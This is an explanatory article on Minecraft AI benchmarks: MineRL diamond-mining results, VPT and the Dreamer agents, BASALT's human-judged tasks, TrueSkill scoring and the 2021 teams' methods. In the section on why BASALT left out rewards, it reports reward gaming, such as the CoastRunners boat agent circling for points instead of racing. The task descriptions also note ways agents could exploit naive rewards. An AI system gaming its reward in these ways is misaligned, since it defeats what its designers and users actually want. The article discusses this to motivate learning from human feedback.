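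The organisers predicted in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) that learning from such sparse rewards would require efficient exploration, human data to start from, or extra rewards along the way. WinOrGoHome later used extra rewards and 2.5 billion frames, and OpenAI started from human data.

### VPT: learning from video, then from practice

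People have posted enormous amounts of Minecraft video online, but a video doesn't record which keys the player pressed, so a program can't clone the player directly. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's solution. OpenAI paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements, then trained a network on 1,962 hours of this play to infer the action at each moment of a video. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one, because the network also has the frames that follow. If the view swings left between two frames, for example, the player moved the mouse left. The network got 90.6 per cent of the key presses right on recordings it had not seen.

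The researchers used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then used behavioural cloning to train a model with half a billion parameters on the labelled video. Training took around nine days on 720 graphics processors. The model controls the game as a person does, with a mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions per second. Its only input is the screen, without MineRL's list of what the agent is carrying. To craft, it has to open a menu and drag items into the right slots.

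With cloning alone, the model made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The researchers next trained a smaller version, with about 248 million parameters, on 3,000 hours of video from the beginnings of games. They then improved it by reinforcement learning in ten-minute episodes, rewarding it for the items that lead to a diamond pickaxe.

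This last stage ran on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs for about six days. It used roughly 14 billion frames according to the paper's main text, or 16.8 billion according to the appendix. That is 1,750 to 2,100 times a MineRL team's frame budget. To prevent catastrophic forgetting, the researchers penalised the agent for moving away from the policy it had learned from video, much as i4DS had done with CLEAR in 2019. Without the penalty, the agent never got beyond the crafting table.

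The finished agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes, obtained diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Human players with the same goal managed 57, 15 and 12 per cent. Baker and colleagues therefore call the agent human-level at mining diamonds, which is true relative to these players. MineRL's own players obtained a diamond in roughly half of their recorded episodes, but they had fifteen minutes, simpler crafting and the diamond itself as their goal, so the two groups of players aren't directly comparable.

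The researchers also ran a control in which reinforcement learning started from random weights, and this agent earned almost no reward. It never learned to collect logs reliably, although it sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves. Since the game controls and rewards were the same, the comparison is much cleaner evidence for the value of human data than anything in the competitions. Baker and colleagues trained each agent only once, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

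VPT's control experiment is weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning could do in MineRL, and it does not show that an agent starting from random weights can't reach a diamond. Breaking a log in VPT's action space takes 60 consecutive frames of attacking. An agent that presses the attack button with probability one half in each frame has a (½)⁶⁰ chance of doing this from a given moment, or about one in a quintillion. MineRL teams could avoid this problem by holding each action for several frames, as CraftRL did.

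### DreamerV3: diamonds without human data

DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a sequence of easier tasks to prepare it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents it as the first algorithm to do so. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

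The algorithm learns a world model, a set of networks that predict what will happen in the game. One network compresses the agent's observations into a short code. Another keeps a memory of earlier codes and actions. From these, the model predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. The agent plays the real game, stores its experience and trains the model on it.

The agent then trains inside the model, using an actor and a critic as i4DS's agent did. It starts from a moment it experienced in the game and simulates the next 16 steps. From one moment in front of a tree, it can try attacking, turning and walking away without using any more game frames. This is useful when frames are scarce, although it takes more computation per frame.

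For each imagined step, the critic learns to predict

R = r + γ [ (1 − λ)v + λR′ ],

where r is the predicted reward, v the critic's own estimate of what follows, and R′ the same target calculated one step later. (If the model predicts that the episode ends, everything after r drops out.) The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the imagined rewards and how much on the critic's estimate. At the end of the 16 steps, the estimate stands in for the rest of the game.

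The discount factor γ, set to 0.997, is one of several design details that help with a task like ObtainDiamond. At 0.997, a diamond 1,000 steps away adds about 51 points to the value of the current action, compared with 0.04 when γ is 0.99.

The reward and value networks also work on a logarithmic scale, which replaces a number x with ln(|x| + 1) and keeps the sign of x. WinOrGoHome's research entry used a similar scale.

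The algorithm encourages exploration with a fixed bonus for varied behaviour. It scales down the agent's returns (its total discounted rewards) when their range is large, but leaves them unchanged when the range is small. While the agent finds few rewards, the bonus outweighs them and the agent keeps trying different things. Once it finds larger rewards, it concentrates on those because they count for more than the bonus.

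Every DreamerV3 agent the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. This is 12.5 times the MineRL budget but a twenty-fifth of what WinOrGoHome used. The result measures whether agents discovered a diamond during training, not how often a trained agent succeeds, so it isn't comparable with VPT's 20 per cent.

Hafner and colleagues report that the earlier algorithms in their comparison got as far as an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. So the low scores of karolisram and Elytra in 2019 were probably due more to the small budget and limited tuning than to any general inability of reinforcement learning to get past a crafting table.

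DreamerV3 had an easier interface than VPT. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 received small images and the inventory, and had special actions for crafting. In these respects it resembled an agent in MineRL's intro track.

### Dreamer 4: recorded play and no practice

The same paper introduces Dreamer 4, which instead learned from human recordings and never played the real game during training. The recordings cover 2,541 hours of play by the people OpenAI had paid for VPT, and include their actions and the events of the game. They contain about 183 million frames, three times as many as MineRL supplied. Like VPT, the agent sees only the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard.

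Training had three stages. First, a large world model learned to predict the recorded video from the players' actions. The researchers then trained it to predict rewards and to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or making a furnace. Finally, the agent practised these tasks by reinforcement learning inside the model. The learning signal was whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. This stage also penalised the agent for straying far from the players' behaviour.

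Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. The table compares Dreamer 4 with an agent trained by ordinary behavioural cloning and with two versions of the world-model agent that had not yet trained on gameplay simulated by the world model.

| Episodes that reached the item | Ordinary clone | World-model clone, no task list | World-model clone | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
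| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 26.5% | 22.0% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 1.2% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Practice in imagination made little difference to the early items, but it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 17 to 29 per cent and produced all seven diamonds. In 2019, i4DS's practice in the real game also made the later items more frequent, but unlike practice in imagination, it never produced an item that the clone had not already obtained.

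The task list made an even larger difference. During the test, the agent received each next step from a handwritten sequence of 25 instructions, beginning with ten logs and ending with diamonds. Without the tasks, the world-model clone hardly ever made an iron pickaxe. Much of Dreamer 4's success therefore depends on people having told it the order of the steps, a kind of knowledge that MineRL's rules tried to exclude.

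Dreamer 4 was also slow, taking 20.7 minutes on average when it did get a diamond. An ObtainDiamond episode ends after 15 minutes, so even fewer of Dreamer 4's episodes would have succeeded under the competition's time limit. However, Dreamer 4 spent some of its time crafting through menus, which a MineRL agent doesn't have to do.

Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data than VPT, not 100 times less as its paper claims. The paper counts the 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found before filtering, but VPT learned from only the 70,000 hours that remained. Dreamer 4 still did far better than the version of VPT that only imitated video, which never made a wooden pickaxe. It obtained diamonds much less often than the version of VPT that also practised in the game, even though it had six times as long to find them.

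### What the competition's rules would have allowed

| | Human recordings | Frames of practice | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL research track, 2021 | 60 million frames | 8 million | None |
| VPT | About 70,000 hours of video, plus about 2,000 hours with recorded actions | 14 to 16.8 billion | Almost 20% of 10-minute episodes |
| DreamerV3 | None | Up to 100 million | Every trained agent found at least one |
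| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | None | 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |

None of these systems would have qualified for the research track. VPT exceeded the limits on data, frames and computing many times over. Dreamer 4 met the limit on frames because it used none, but it learned from recordings that the competition did not supply and followed a handwritten order of tasks. The researchers trained its models on between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialised AI chips, while a MineRL team had one graphics processor from 2014.

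DreamerV3 came closest to what the organisers wanted. It used the same settings for more than 150 tasks in very different domains, so its designers had not tailored it to Minecraft. But it needed far too many frames, and its crafting actions and inventory were not disguised.

DreamerV3 also made no use of MineRL's recordings. A natural next step would be to train a world model on them and then let the agent practise for eight million frames. Dreamer 4 suggests that training such a world model is feasible. In a separate test, its world model learned most of what it needed to know about the effects of actions from 100 hours of video with recorded actions, although it also had the remaining 2,400 hours of video without them. MineRL has more than 800 hours of recordings, all with actions.

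Whether anyone has solved the eight-million-frame problem depends on how strictly one defines it. *RL-GPT* reported diamonds after only three million samples in 2024, but it used program code from a language model that already contained a great deal of knowledge about Minecraft. None of the systems described here has obtained a diamond under the research track's full rules, with disguised actions, one old graphics processor and no outside data. The most recent of them, Dreamer 4, dates from September 2025, so a later method may have done it.

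## BASALT's four tasks and how human judges score them

The BASALT competitions (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) set tasks that people can describe in a few sentences but that a program cannot easily check, such as building a house in the style of the surrounding village. A program could measure success in the earlier Diamond competitions by checking the agent's inventory, but BASALT relied on human judges, who compared videos of the agents and decided which had done better.

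BASALT was meant to encourage research on learning from human feedback. The organisers use "feedback" for any information people give about what they want, including recordings of the task, choices between two attempts and labels on images. Behavioural cloning is therefore one of the methods they had in mind.

### Why the organisers left out the reward

A reward function applies in every situation an agent can reach, including those its programmer never considered. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) argues that a written reward is only possibly faulty evidence of what its designers want, but that a learning agent treats it as the full definition of good behaviour.

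One example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to maximise the score by circling in a lagoon and hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of winning the race.

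The organisers also argue that many benchmarks are poor tests of methods that learn from people. Researchers usually take a standard reinforcement learning benchmark, hide its reward from the agent, train the agent on human feedback, and then measure how much of the hidden reward it earns. This only works if the agent needs the feedback to learn what the goal is, and in many benchmarks the environment itself reveals the goal.

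Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents to play Atari games without access to the score. Each agent predicted a summary of the next image from the current image and its action. Its reward was the squared error of that prediction, so it sought out what it could not yet predict. These agents scored more than a random player in 70 or 75 per cent of the 48 Atari games, depending on how the network summarised the images. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes less predictable as the game goes on. Losing brings back the familiar full wall, so a curious agent avoids losing and collects points as a by-product.

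Another is Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied it with GAIL, the imitation method that trains a second network to recognise the expert's behaviour. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the probability that this network assigns to an action being the expert's. The researchers left the network untrained and fixed D at 0.5, so every action earned log 2, or about 0.69. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that falls after ten steps collects 6.6, and one that stays up indefinitely collects 69. The agent learned to stay up without seeing any demonstrations, which was enough to get about a third of the expert's score and to beat behavioural cloning.

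The same form of reward failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 expert demonstrations. When the reward is always positive, the agent can collect more of it by not finishing. It helped in Hopper only because surviving is most of the task there, which is what the organisers object to.

The Atari evidence is weaker than the proposal suggests. Doing better than a random player is a low standard, and in a few games the curious agents did worse than random. But the argument requires only that some popular benchmarks have this flaw, and Hopper clearly does.

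The organisers chose Minecraft because its players pursue many different goals. An agent that only survives or explores will not end up building a house. FindCave, the simplest of the four tasks, may be a partial exception. An agent drawn to unfamiliar views might well wander into a cave, but it would have no reason to stop there.

Shah and colleagues also had uses outside games in mind. They imagine a woman who tells her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, without realising that she then couldn't pay her rent. A human assistant would point this out. Nobody can list in advance all the orders that an AI assistant should question, but it could learn from people which ones they would question. They suggest that laws could similarly require AI systems to match what a reasonable person means by "fair" or "safe" where nobody can define the word formally. They acknowledge that people disagree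 about this and that learning from feedback does not settle whose opinion a system should follow.

### The four tasks

Each team submitted a separate agent for each task. The agent had to recognise when it had finished and then end the episode, by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing Escape in 2022. The time limits and detailed instructions below are from the 2022 contest, as reproduced in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

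**FindCave.** The agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a natural cave and end the episode inside it. It may not dig down from the surface. An agent could earn a simple reward for being underground, or for standing in the dark with stone overhead, by digging a hole and sitting in it. A programmer with full access to the simulator could probably write a better test, so part of the difficulty comes from the rule against using that access, not from vagueness in the word "cave".

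**MakeWaterfall.** The agent starts in steep hills with a bucket of water (two in 2021). Within five minutes it has to make a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and take a "picture", which is its view when it ends the episode. A program could detect flowing water, but it would accept a bucket emptied over a ledge one block high. The judges also had to consider whether the picture was attractive, which a program couldn't assess.

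**CreateVillageAnimalPen.** The agent starts with fences, gates and animal feed. It has five minutes to build a pen beside a village house and lure in at least two animals of the same kind, without harming the village. If the agent were rewarded only for having two animals inside a fence, it could take them from a villager's pen or flatten a farm to make room. A programmer could subtract points for both, but there are many other ways to damage a village, and each would need its own penalty.

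**BuildVillageHouse.** The agent has twelve minutes to build a new house in the style of the village, in a suitable place and without damaging anything, and then turn around slowly so that the walls and roof are visible. A program that checked only for walls, a door and a roof would accept a log cabin in a sandstone desert village. One that compared the new house block by block with its neighbours would score an exact copy highest, but the instructions state a preference for slight deviations within the same style.

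In the recordings described in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023), experienced players took about one minute on average to find a cave and six and a half minutes to build a house.

### The rules

BASALT's organisers let teams hand-write strategies, which the restricted Diamond contests had banned. They reasoned that the real world does not limit how engineers build a system, so teams could write scripts, make their own recordings, label images or have people advise the agent during training. AIcrowd offered 40 to 80 demonstrations per task in 2021, but teams did not have to use them.

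The main rule barred teams from using information from inside the simulator that the agent would not normally receive, such as its distance from a tree or the types of all the blocks around it. The rule also applied during training, so teams could not use this data to write a reward function. The organisers chose this rule because engineers working on real problems rarely have a perfect simulator.

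Teams could use at most four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback to train for all four tasks together. The organisers had to be able to repeat the training with their own contractors, so a team that wanted live feedback had to provide an interface that a fluent English speaker could use after reading at most ten pages of instructions. Before retraining the top entries, the organisers deleted all files over 30 MB to keep out large pre-trained models.

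BASALT's judges scored the agent that a team had submitted, whereas in the Diamond research track the retrained agent earned the final score. The BASALT organisers retrained agents only to check that teams had followed the rules. They would disqualify a team if the retrained agent was much worse than the submitted one, but *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that no disqualification was necessary.

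They also report that participants asked hardly any questions about the rules, unlike in other competitions. The disadvantage of such freedom is that a team could do well with scripts and learn little from people. The organisers relied on the tasks to discourage this, hoping that four very different tasks, all of which counted towards the result, would make developing a general method more attractive than writing four separate programs.

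### From two videos to a score

The organisers recorded the agents in a set of test worlds. For each match they picked two agents and one world, and showed a judge both videos along with the task description. The judge decided which agent had done the task better, or declared a draw. The organisers argue in *BEDD* that if judges gave marks out of ten instead, it would be hard to ensure that a mark meant the same for one agent as for another.

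TrueSkill, a rating system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel published in 2006, converts the results into ratings. It gives each agent two numbers, μ for the best estimate of its skill and σ for the uncertainty of that estimate. The organisers preferred it to Elo, the rating system used in chess, partly because Elo does not track uncertainty.

If draws are ignored and agent A beats agent B, the ratings change as follows:

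new μ of A = μ_A + (σ_A² / c) · v

new μ of B = μ_B − (σ_B² / c) · v

where c = √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²), t = (μ_A − μ_B) / c, and v = φ(t) / Φ(t).

The constant β measures how much an agent's performance varies from match to match. φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. The factor v is small when the favourite wins and large when the underdog wins. TrueSkill also reduces the uncertainty in both agents' ratings by multiplying each σ² by 1 − (σ²/c²) · v(v + t).

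Suppose that two new agents meet. With the usual starting values, both have μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17. Then c is 13.18, t is 0 and v is 0.80, so the winner's rating rises by 4.2 points to 29.2 and the loser's falls by 4.2 to 20.8. Both uncertainties fall to 7.2. If the two agents meet again, the ratings move by only 1.8 points if the same agent wins, but by 5.7 if the other one does.

Each match tends to change the ratings less as results accumulate. Shah and colleagues report that the uncertainty, σ, was typically around 0.7 by the end of the 2021 evaluation. A match between two equally rated agents with that uncertainty changes each rating by less than 0.1. A draw moves two ratings closer together or, if they are already equal, only reduces the uncertainty.

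Agents have a separate rating for each task, and the organisers had to combine the four. They converted each rating x into

(x − mean) / max(standard deviation, 1),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of all the agents' ratings on that task. A team's final score is the average of its four results.

The original proposal divided scores by the standard deviation alone, so that all four tasks would have equal influence. But when all the agents are about equally good or bad at a task, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns meaningless differences into large ones. The organisers therefore never divide by less than 1.

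This mattered a lot in 2021. No agent made much progress on BuildVillageHouse, and scores ranged only from −0.12 to 0.18. Their standard deviation was about 0.09, so without the floor every difference would have been more than ten times as large, and the best agent would have scored about 2. Yet the entire range was less than half the typical uncertainty of a single rating. Recalculating the published results without the floor also moves KAIROS, the winning team, to fourth place.

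The choice of 1 is somewhat arbitrary but reasonable, because a one-point lead in rating is a modest advantage. With the usual value of β, and if there were no draws, the higher-rated agent would win about 57 per cent of matches between the two. The floor's drawback is that the task on which the agents differed least had almost no influence on the ranking, and in 2021 that was also the task the organisers had intended to be the hardest.

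### How far to trust the judging

Scoring a Diamond agent takes only computing time, but people had to watch every BASALT match. The proposal estimated that judging would cost about $100 per submission, so the organisers paid for it only at the end. During the 2021 contest, they relied on participants and website visitors to compare the videos, with a small lottery as an incentive, but too few did. Shah and colleagues report that the final ranking, based on thousands of comparisons by paid contractors, was completely different from the public one. For most of the contest, teams therefore had no reliable way to tell whether a change had improved their agent.

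In 2022 the organisers collected 3,049 usable comparisons, which took 273 hours of work, or more than five minutes each. The judges chose a winner, explained their choice in writing, and answered further questions, such as which player seemed more human. The organisers later released these judgments for other researchers.

The ratings are still considerably noisy even after thousands of comparisons. If each of a team's four ratings has an uncertainty of 0.7 and the errors are independent, the team's average is uncertain by up to 0.35, and the difference between two teams by up to 0.5. So gaps of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a second evaluation might have put the top three teams of 2021 in a different order.

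More comparisons would reduce this noise, but not any bias that the judges share. For example, they might all overlook damage to a village because it happened early in the video. The proposal treats this as a minor problem for a competition, since teams should aim to satisfy the judges whatever their preferences. That is fair for awarding prizes, but the judges' choices are an imperfect measure of whether a method does what people really want. They are probably still a much better measure than a programmed reward.

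Scores from different years are not comparable because they depend on which other agents took part. The winning averages were 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022, but the 2022 ratings covered a different set of agents and included two human experts, who raised the mean.

The judging also changed between the two contests. In 2021 the organisers hired a small group of contractors (the acknowledgements list eight people). In 2022 they recruited 65 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These workers needed a long record of accepted work and a pass on a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. The organisers read the written justifications and removed 417 poor answers, about 12 per cent of the total.

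According to Milani and colleagues, 80 per cent of the comparisons in 2021 were draws. In 2022 the share was much lower:

| Task, 2022 | Comparisons | Draws | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 201 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 404 | 44% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 320 | 44% |

Milani and colleagues recommend the new procedure for future competitions, and found the written justifications very helpful for filtering out careless answers. A hurried judge can always answer "draw", so requiring a reason may well have made people watch more closely. But it may also have led them to name a winner when they saw no real difference. Fewer draws are an improvement only if the additional choices are sound, and a draw is the right answer when neither agent builds anything.

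The organisers caution that the change of judges may explain the difference. The agents may also have become easier to tell apart. Many of the 2022 teams built on OpenAI's VPT, and all of the 2022 agents could at least find their way around. The videos also differed, because the 2022 contest used a new version of the simulator. According to AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, agents in this version had to craft through the same menus as human players.

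The two human experts and an agent that acted at random must also have lowered the share of draws, since most judges would have had little trouble choosing a winner in their matches. If all 17 players in the 2022 ratings had met equally often, a third of the matches would have involved at least one of these three. Even if none of those matches had ended in a draw, draws would have made up only about 56 per cent of the rest, so these three players cannot explain the whole fall from 80 per cent. To separate the effect of the new judges from that of the new agents, the organisers would have had to show the Mechanical Turk workers some of the 2021 videos.

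## The 2021 BASALT competition: three different methods, nearly equal scores

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021. The top three had similar scores but used very different methods. KAIROS, the winner, wrote a plan for each task by hand and used learning mainly to recognise what the agent was looking at and to move around. Obsidian, in second place, applied one imitation algorithm to every task. NotYourRL, in third, tried to learn a reward from preferences but submitted an agent that only imitated the recordings.

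### The results

Shah and colleagues give the final scores as TrueSkill ratings relative to the average agent. The baseline is a behavioural-cloning program that the organisers supplied as an example.

| Team | Average | Waterfall | Cave | House | Animal pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 2.81 | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| Obsidian | 0.61 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.59 |
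| mina | 0.05 | −0.71 | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| yamato.kataoka | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Reforcos_de_Minecraft | −0.17 | 0.18 | −0.60 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| UEF | −0.19 | −0.49 | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| chrischongtt | −0.30 | −0.32 | −0.60 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| Granite | −0.41 | −0.61 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −1.12 |
| PA-P | −0.49 | −0.76 | −0.36 | −0.05 | −0.79 |

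KAIROS came first only because of its waterfall score. It scored 2.81 on that task, which contributed 0.70 points to its four-task average of 0.67. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, compared with 0.74 for Obsidian, 0.69 for NotYourRL and 0.30 for mina. KAIROS did about as well as the cloning baseline at finding caves.

The waterfall result is probably the most reliable in the table. Each rating typically has an uncertainty of 0.7, so the difference between two agents on one task is uncertain by about one point. KAIROS led the next team by 2.6 points on the waterfall task. NotYourRL led by only 0.59 on the animal pen and Obsidian by only 0.27 on the cave, and either lead could be due to chance.

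The organisers acknowledge that the order of the top three is uncertain, but they describe the gap between those three and the other teams as large. The scores support the second claim less well, because third-placed NotYourRL finished only 0.50 points ahead of mina, a difference that noise alone could explain. Mina could therefore have taken third place in another evaluation, although it would have been unlikely to win.

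### KAIROS: a plan written by hand

The KAIROS team came from the US Army's research laboratory and two American universities. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich et al., 2021) reports that the team first tried plain behavioural cloning and GAIL. Behavioural cloning performed poorly with so few demonstrations, and GAIL needed more computing time than the rules allowed. The team then divided each task into steps and used learning only for those it could not easily program.

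A state machine controls the agent. This is a handwritten list of steps with a condition for moving from each one to the next. For the waterfall, the agent:

1. walks around until it appears to be at the top of a mountain;
2. stacks a few blocks to make the waterfall higher;
3. looks down and empties the bucket;
4. walks forward, away from the water;
5. turns around and throws the snowball that ends the episode.

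The program had to judge from a 64 by 64 pixel image whether the agent was at the top of a mountain. The team therefore labelled 81,888 images from the recordings and trained a network to recognise twelve situations, such as being inside a cave, facing a wall, or looking at animals or flat open ground. A thirteenth label, "none", covered everything else and made up 54 per cent of the labels. Only 0.81 per cent showed animals inside a pen, so the team sampled rarer labels more often during training. Each label's weight was 1 minus its share of the total, or 0.46 for "none" and 0.99 for animals in a pen.

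The agent also needed to find its way back to things it had seen. The rules did not allow it to read its position from the simulator, so the program estimated the position from the agent's actions. Walking speed in Minecraft is 4.317 metres per second, so for each frame of walking the program added 0.216 metres in the direction the agent was facing. It marked animals, water and caves on the resulting map. The estimate became wrong when something blocked the agent, because the program could not reliably detect obstacles. Five seconds of walking into a wall would put the estimate off by about 22 metres.

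For the remaining part, the team used behavioural cloning to train a walking policy for each task on the demonstrations, after removing every action except movement. To build the pen and the house, the agent repeated the actions that a player had taken in one of the recordings. The task asked for a house that matched the village's style, but the published steps for the house include no check of that style.

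Goecks and colleagues tested how much the combination helped by comparing their hybrid agent with an ordinary clone, an "engineered" version that walked around at random, and the human recordings. Seven judges made 268 comparisons. The table gives the ratings for which player did the task best, with uncertainties of 1.2 to 2.5 points.

| Task | Clone | Engineered | Hybrid | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
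| Cave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Animal pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| Average | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

The hybrid convincingly outscored the clone, but its average lead over the engineered version was only 1.3 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.0, and the engineered version did better on the house task. The handwritten plan barely helped on the cave task, where the agent spends nearly all its time searching. This agrees with the official results, in which KAIROS scored −0.23 on that task and the baseline scored −0.26.

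The comparison does not show how much the 81,888 labels contributed, because the engineered version also used the trained image classifier and differed from the hybrid only in how it walked. An agent with the same plan but no classifier would have tested the labels, but the paper does not include one.

The hybrid also beat the human players at making waterfalls, winning 70 per cent of their direct comparisons. With 268 judgments spread over four tasks and six pairings, that probably means about eight wins out of eleven. Goecks and colleagues explain that the recorded players were not always able or willing to follow the instructions. The agent always made a high waterfall and photographed it from a short distance away, and such reliability may matter more than skill on a task with so few steps.

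KAIROS also won the official prize for the most human-like agent. In the team's own test, judges rated the hybrid more human-like than the clone, by 26.9 to 20.1, even though the clone had learned all its behavior from people. The team attributed this to the clone often getting stuck in water, while the hybrid had a handwritten routine for getting out.

### Obsidian: values that contain a reward

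Obsidian trained its agents with inverse soft Q-learning, or IQ-Learn, without labels or a handwritten plan. Garg, a member of the team, had introduced the method with Chakraborty and colleagues a few months earlier in *IQ-Learn* (2021).

IQ-Learn is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the players' behaviour the best choice. GAIL and similar methods train two networks against each other, which is often unstable. IQ-Learn needs only a Q-network, because the Q-values determine both the policy and the reward.

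The policy follows from the values as in SQIL, with the probability of each action proportional to exp Q(s, a). The overall value of a situation is

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over all actions. To get the reward, Garg and colleagues solve the soft Bellman equation for r:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

Suppose an agent in front of a tree can only attack or turn away, with values of 3 and 1. The exponentials of these values are 20.1 and 2.7, so the agent attacks 88 per cent of the time. If attacking leads to a situation worth 2.5 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward for attacking is 3 − 0.99 × 2.5, or about 0.5. If turning away leads to a situation worth 3, its implied reward is 1 − 0.99 × 3, or about −2. Nobody specified these rewards, but they are the only ones consistent with the values.

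Training then has to find the right values. In slightly simplified notation, it maximises

J(Q) = E over the players' steps of [ φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′)) ] − (1 − γ) · E over starting situations of [ V(s₀) ],

where E stands for an average. The expression inside φ is the implied reward, so the first term favours values that give the players' actions a high reward. The second term keeps the network from achieving this by raising every value at once. The function φ limits how much a large reward can help. In the version that Garg and colleagues used on Atari games, φ(x) = x − x²/4α. With α at 0.5, for example, this is greatest when the reward is 1, and a larger reward makes the objective worse.

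In practice, the method estimates the second term from the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over steps in the training data. If the data contain only the players' steps, the two terms combine into Q(s, a) − V(s), apart from the penalty on large rewards. This difference is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the player's action, which is what behavioural cloning maximises.

Obsidian used the online version, in which half of each batch comes from the agent's own play. Training then raises the implied rewards for what the players did and lowers them for what the agent does. SQIL makes a similar distinction but fixes the rewards at 1 and 0, whereas IQ-Learn lets them vary from step to step.

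IQ-Learn had done well on standard tests. With a single demonstration, it taught a simulated humanoid robot to score 5,227 points, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On Atari games, with 20 demonstrations, its scores on a scale from random play to expert play were three to seven times those of SQIL. But these tasks are much shorter and more repetitive than building a pen for animals.

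For BASALT, the team added an LSTM to give the network a memory. According to Shah and colleagues, the agent then learned behaviour that networks without a memory did not, such as swimming, which requires repeating one action for a long time. The memory helped most in the waterfall task. The current image alone may not show whether the agent has already emptied its bucket, so an agent without a memory may wander off. With the LSTM, the agent learned to stay nearby and end the episode, and training on longer sequences helped further.

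The team changed only the list of actions, the description of the inventory, a few settings such as network size, and the length of training from task to task. It also removed recorded frames in which the player did nothing and shifted the images sideways at random to add variety. Because the agent tended to stop too early, the team let it end an episode only when it was sufficiently confident.

Obsidian came closest to the general method the organisers had hoped for, and its score depended less on any one task than the scores of the other two leaders did. Without its best task, it would still have averaged 0.45, compared with 0.20 for NotYourRL. It is unclear how much of this was due to IQ-Learn, because the team published no comparison with a behavioural clone that had the same memory and data processing. Recurrent clones had also already done well in the Diamond competitions.

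### NotYourRL: learning a reward from comparisons

NotYourRL wanted its agent to improve beyond imitation by practising with a learned reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had shown that a network can learn a reward from people's choices between short video clips. In one experiment, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a reward formula. They used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

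The network, called a reward model, gives a reward to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

P = exp R₁ / (exp R₁ + exp R₂).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Its prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals. If one clip of an agent building a fence has a total of 2.0 and another has 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 82 per cent of the time.

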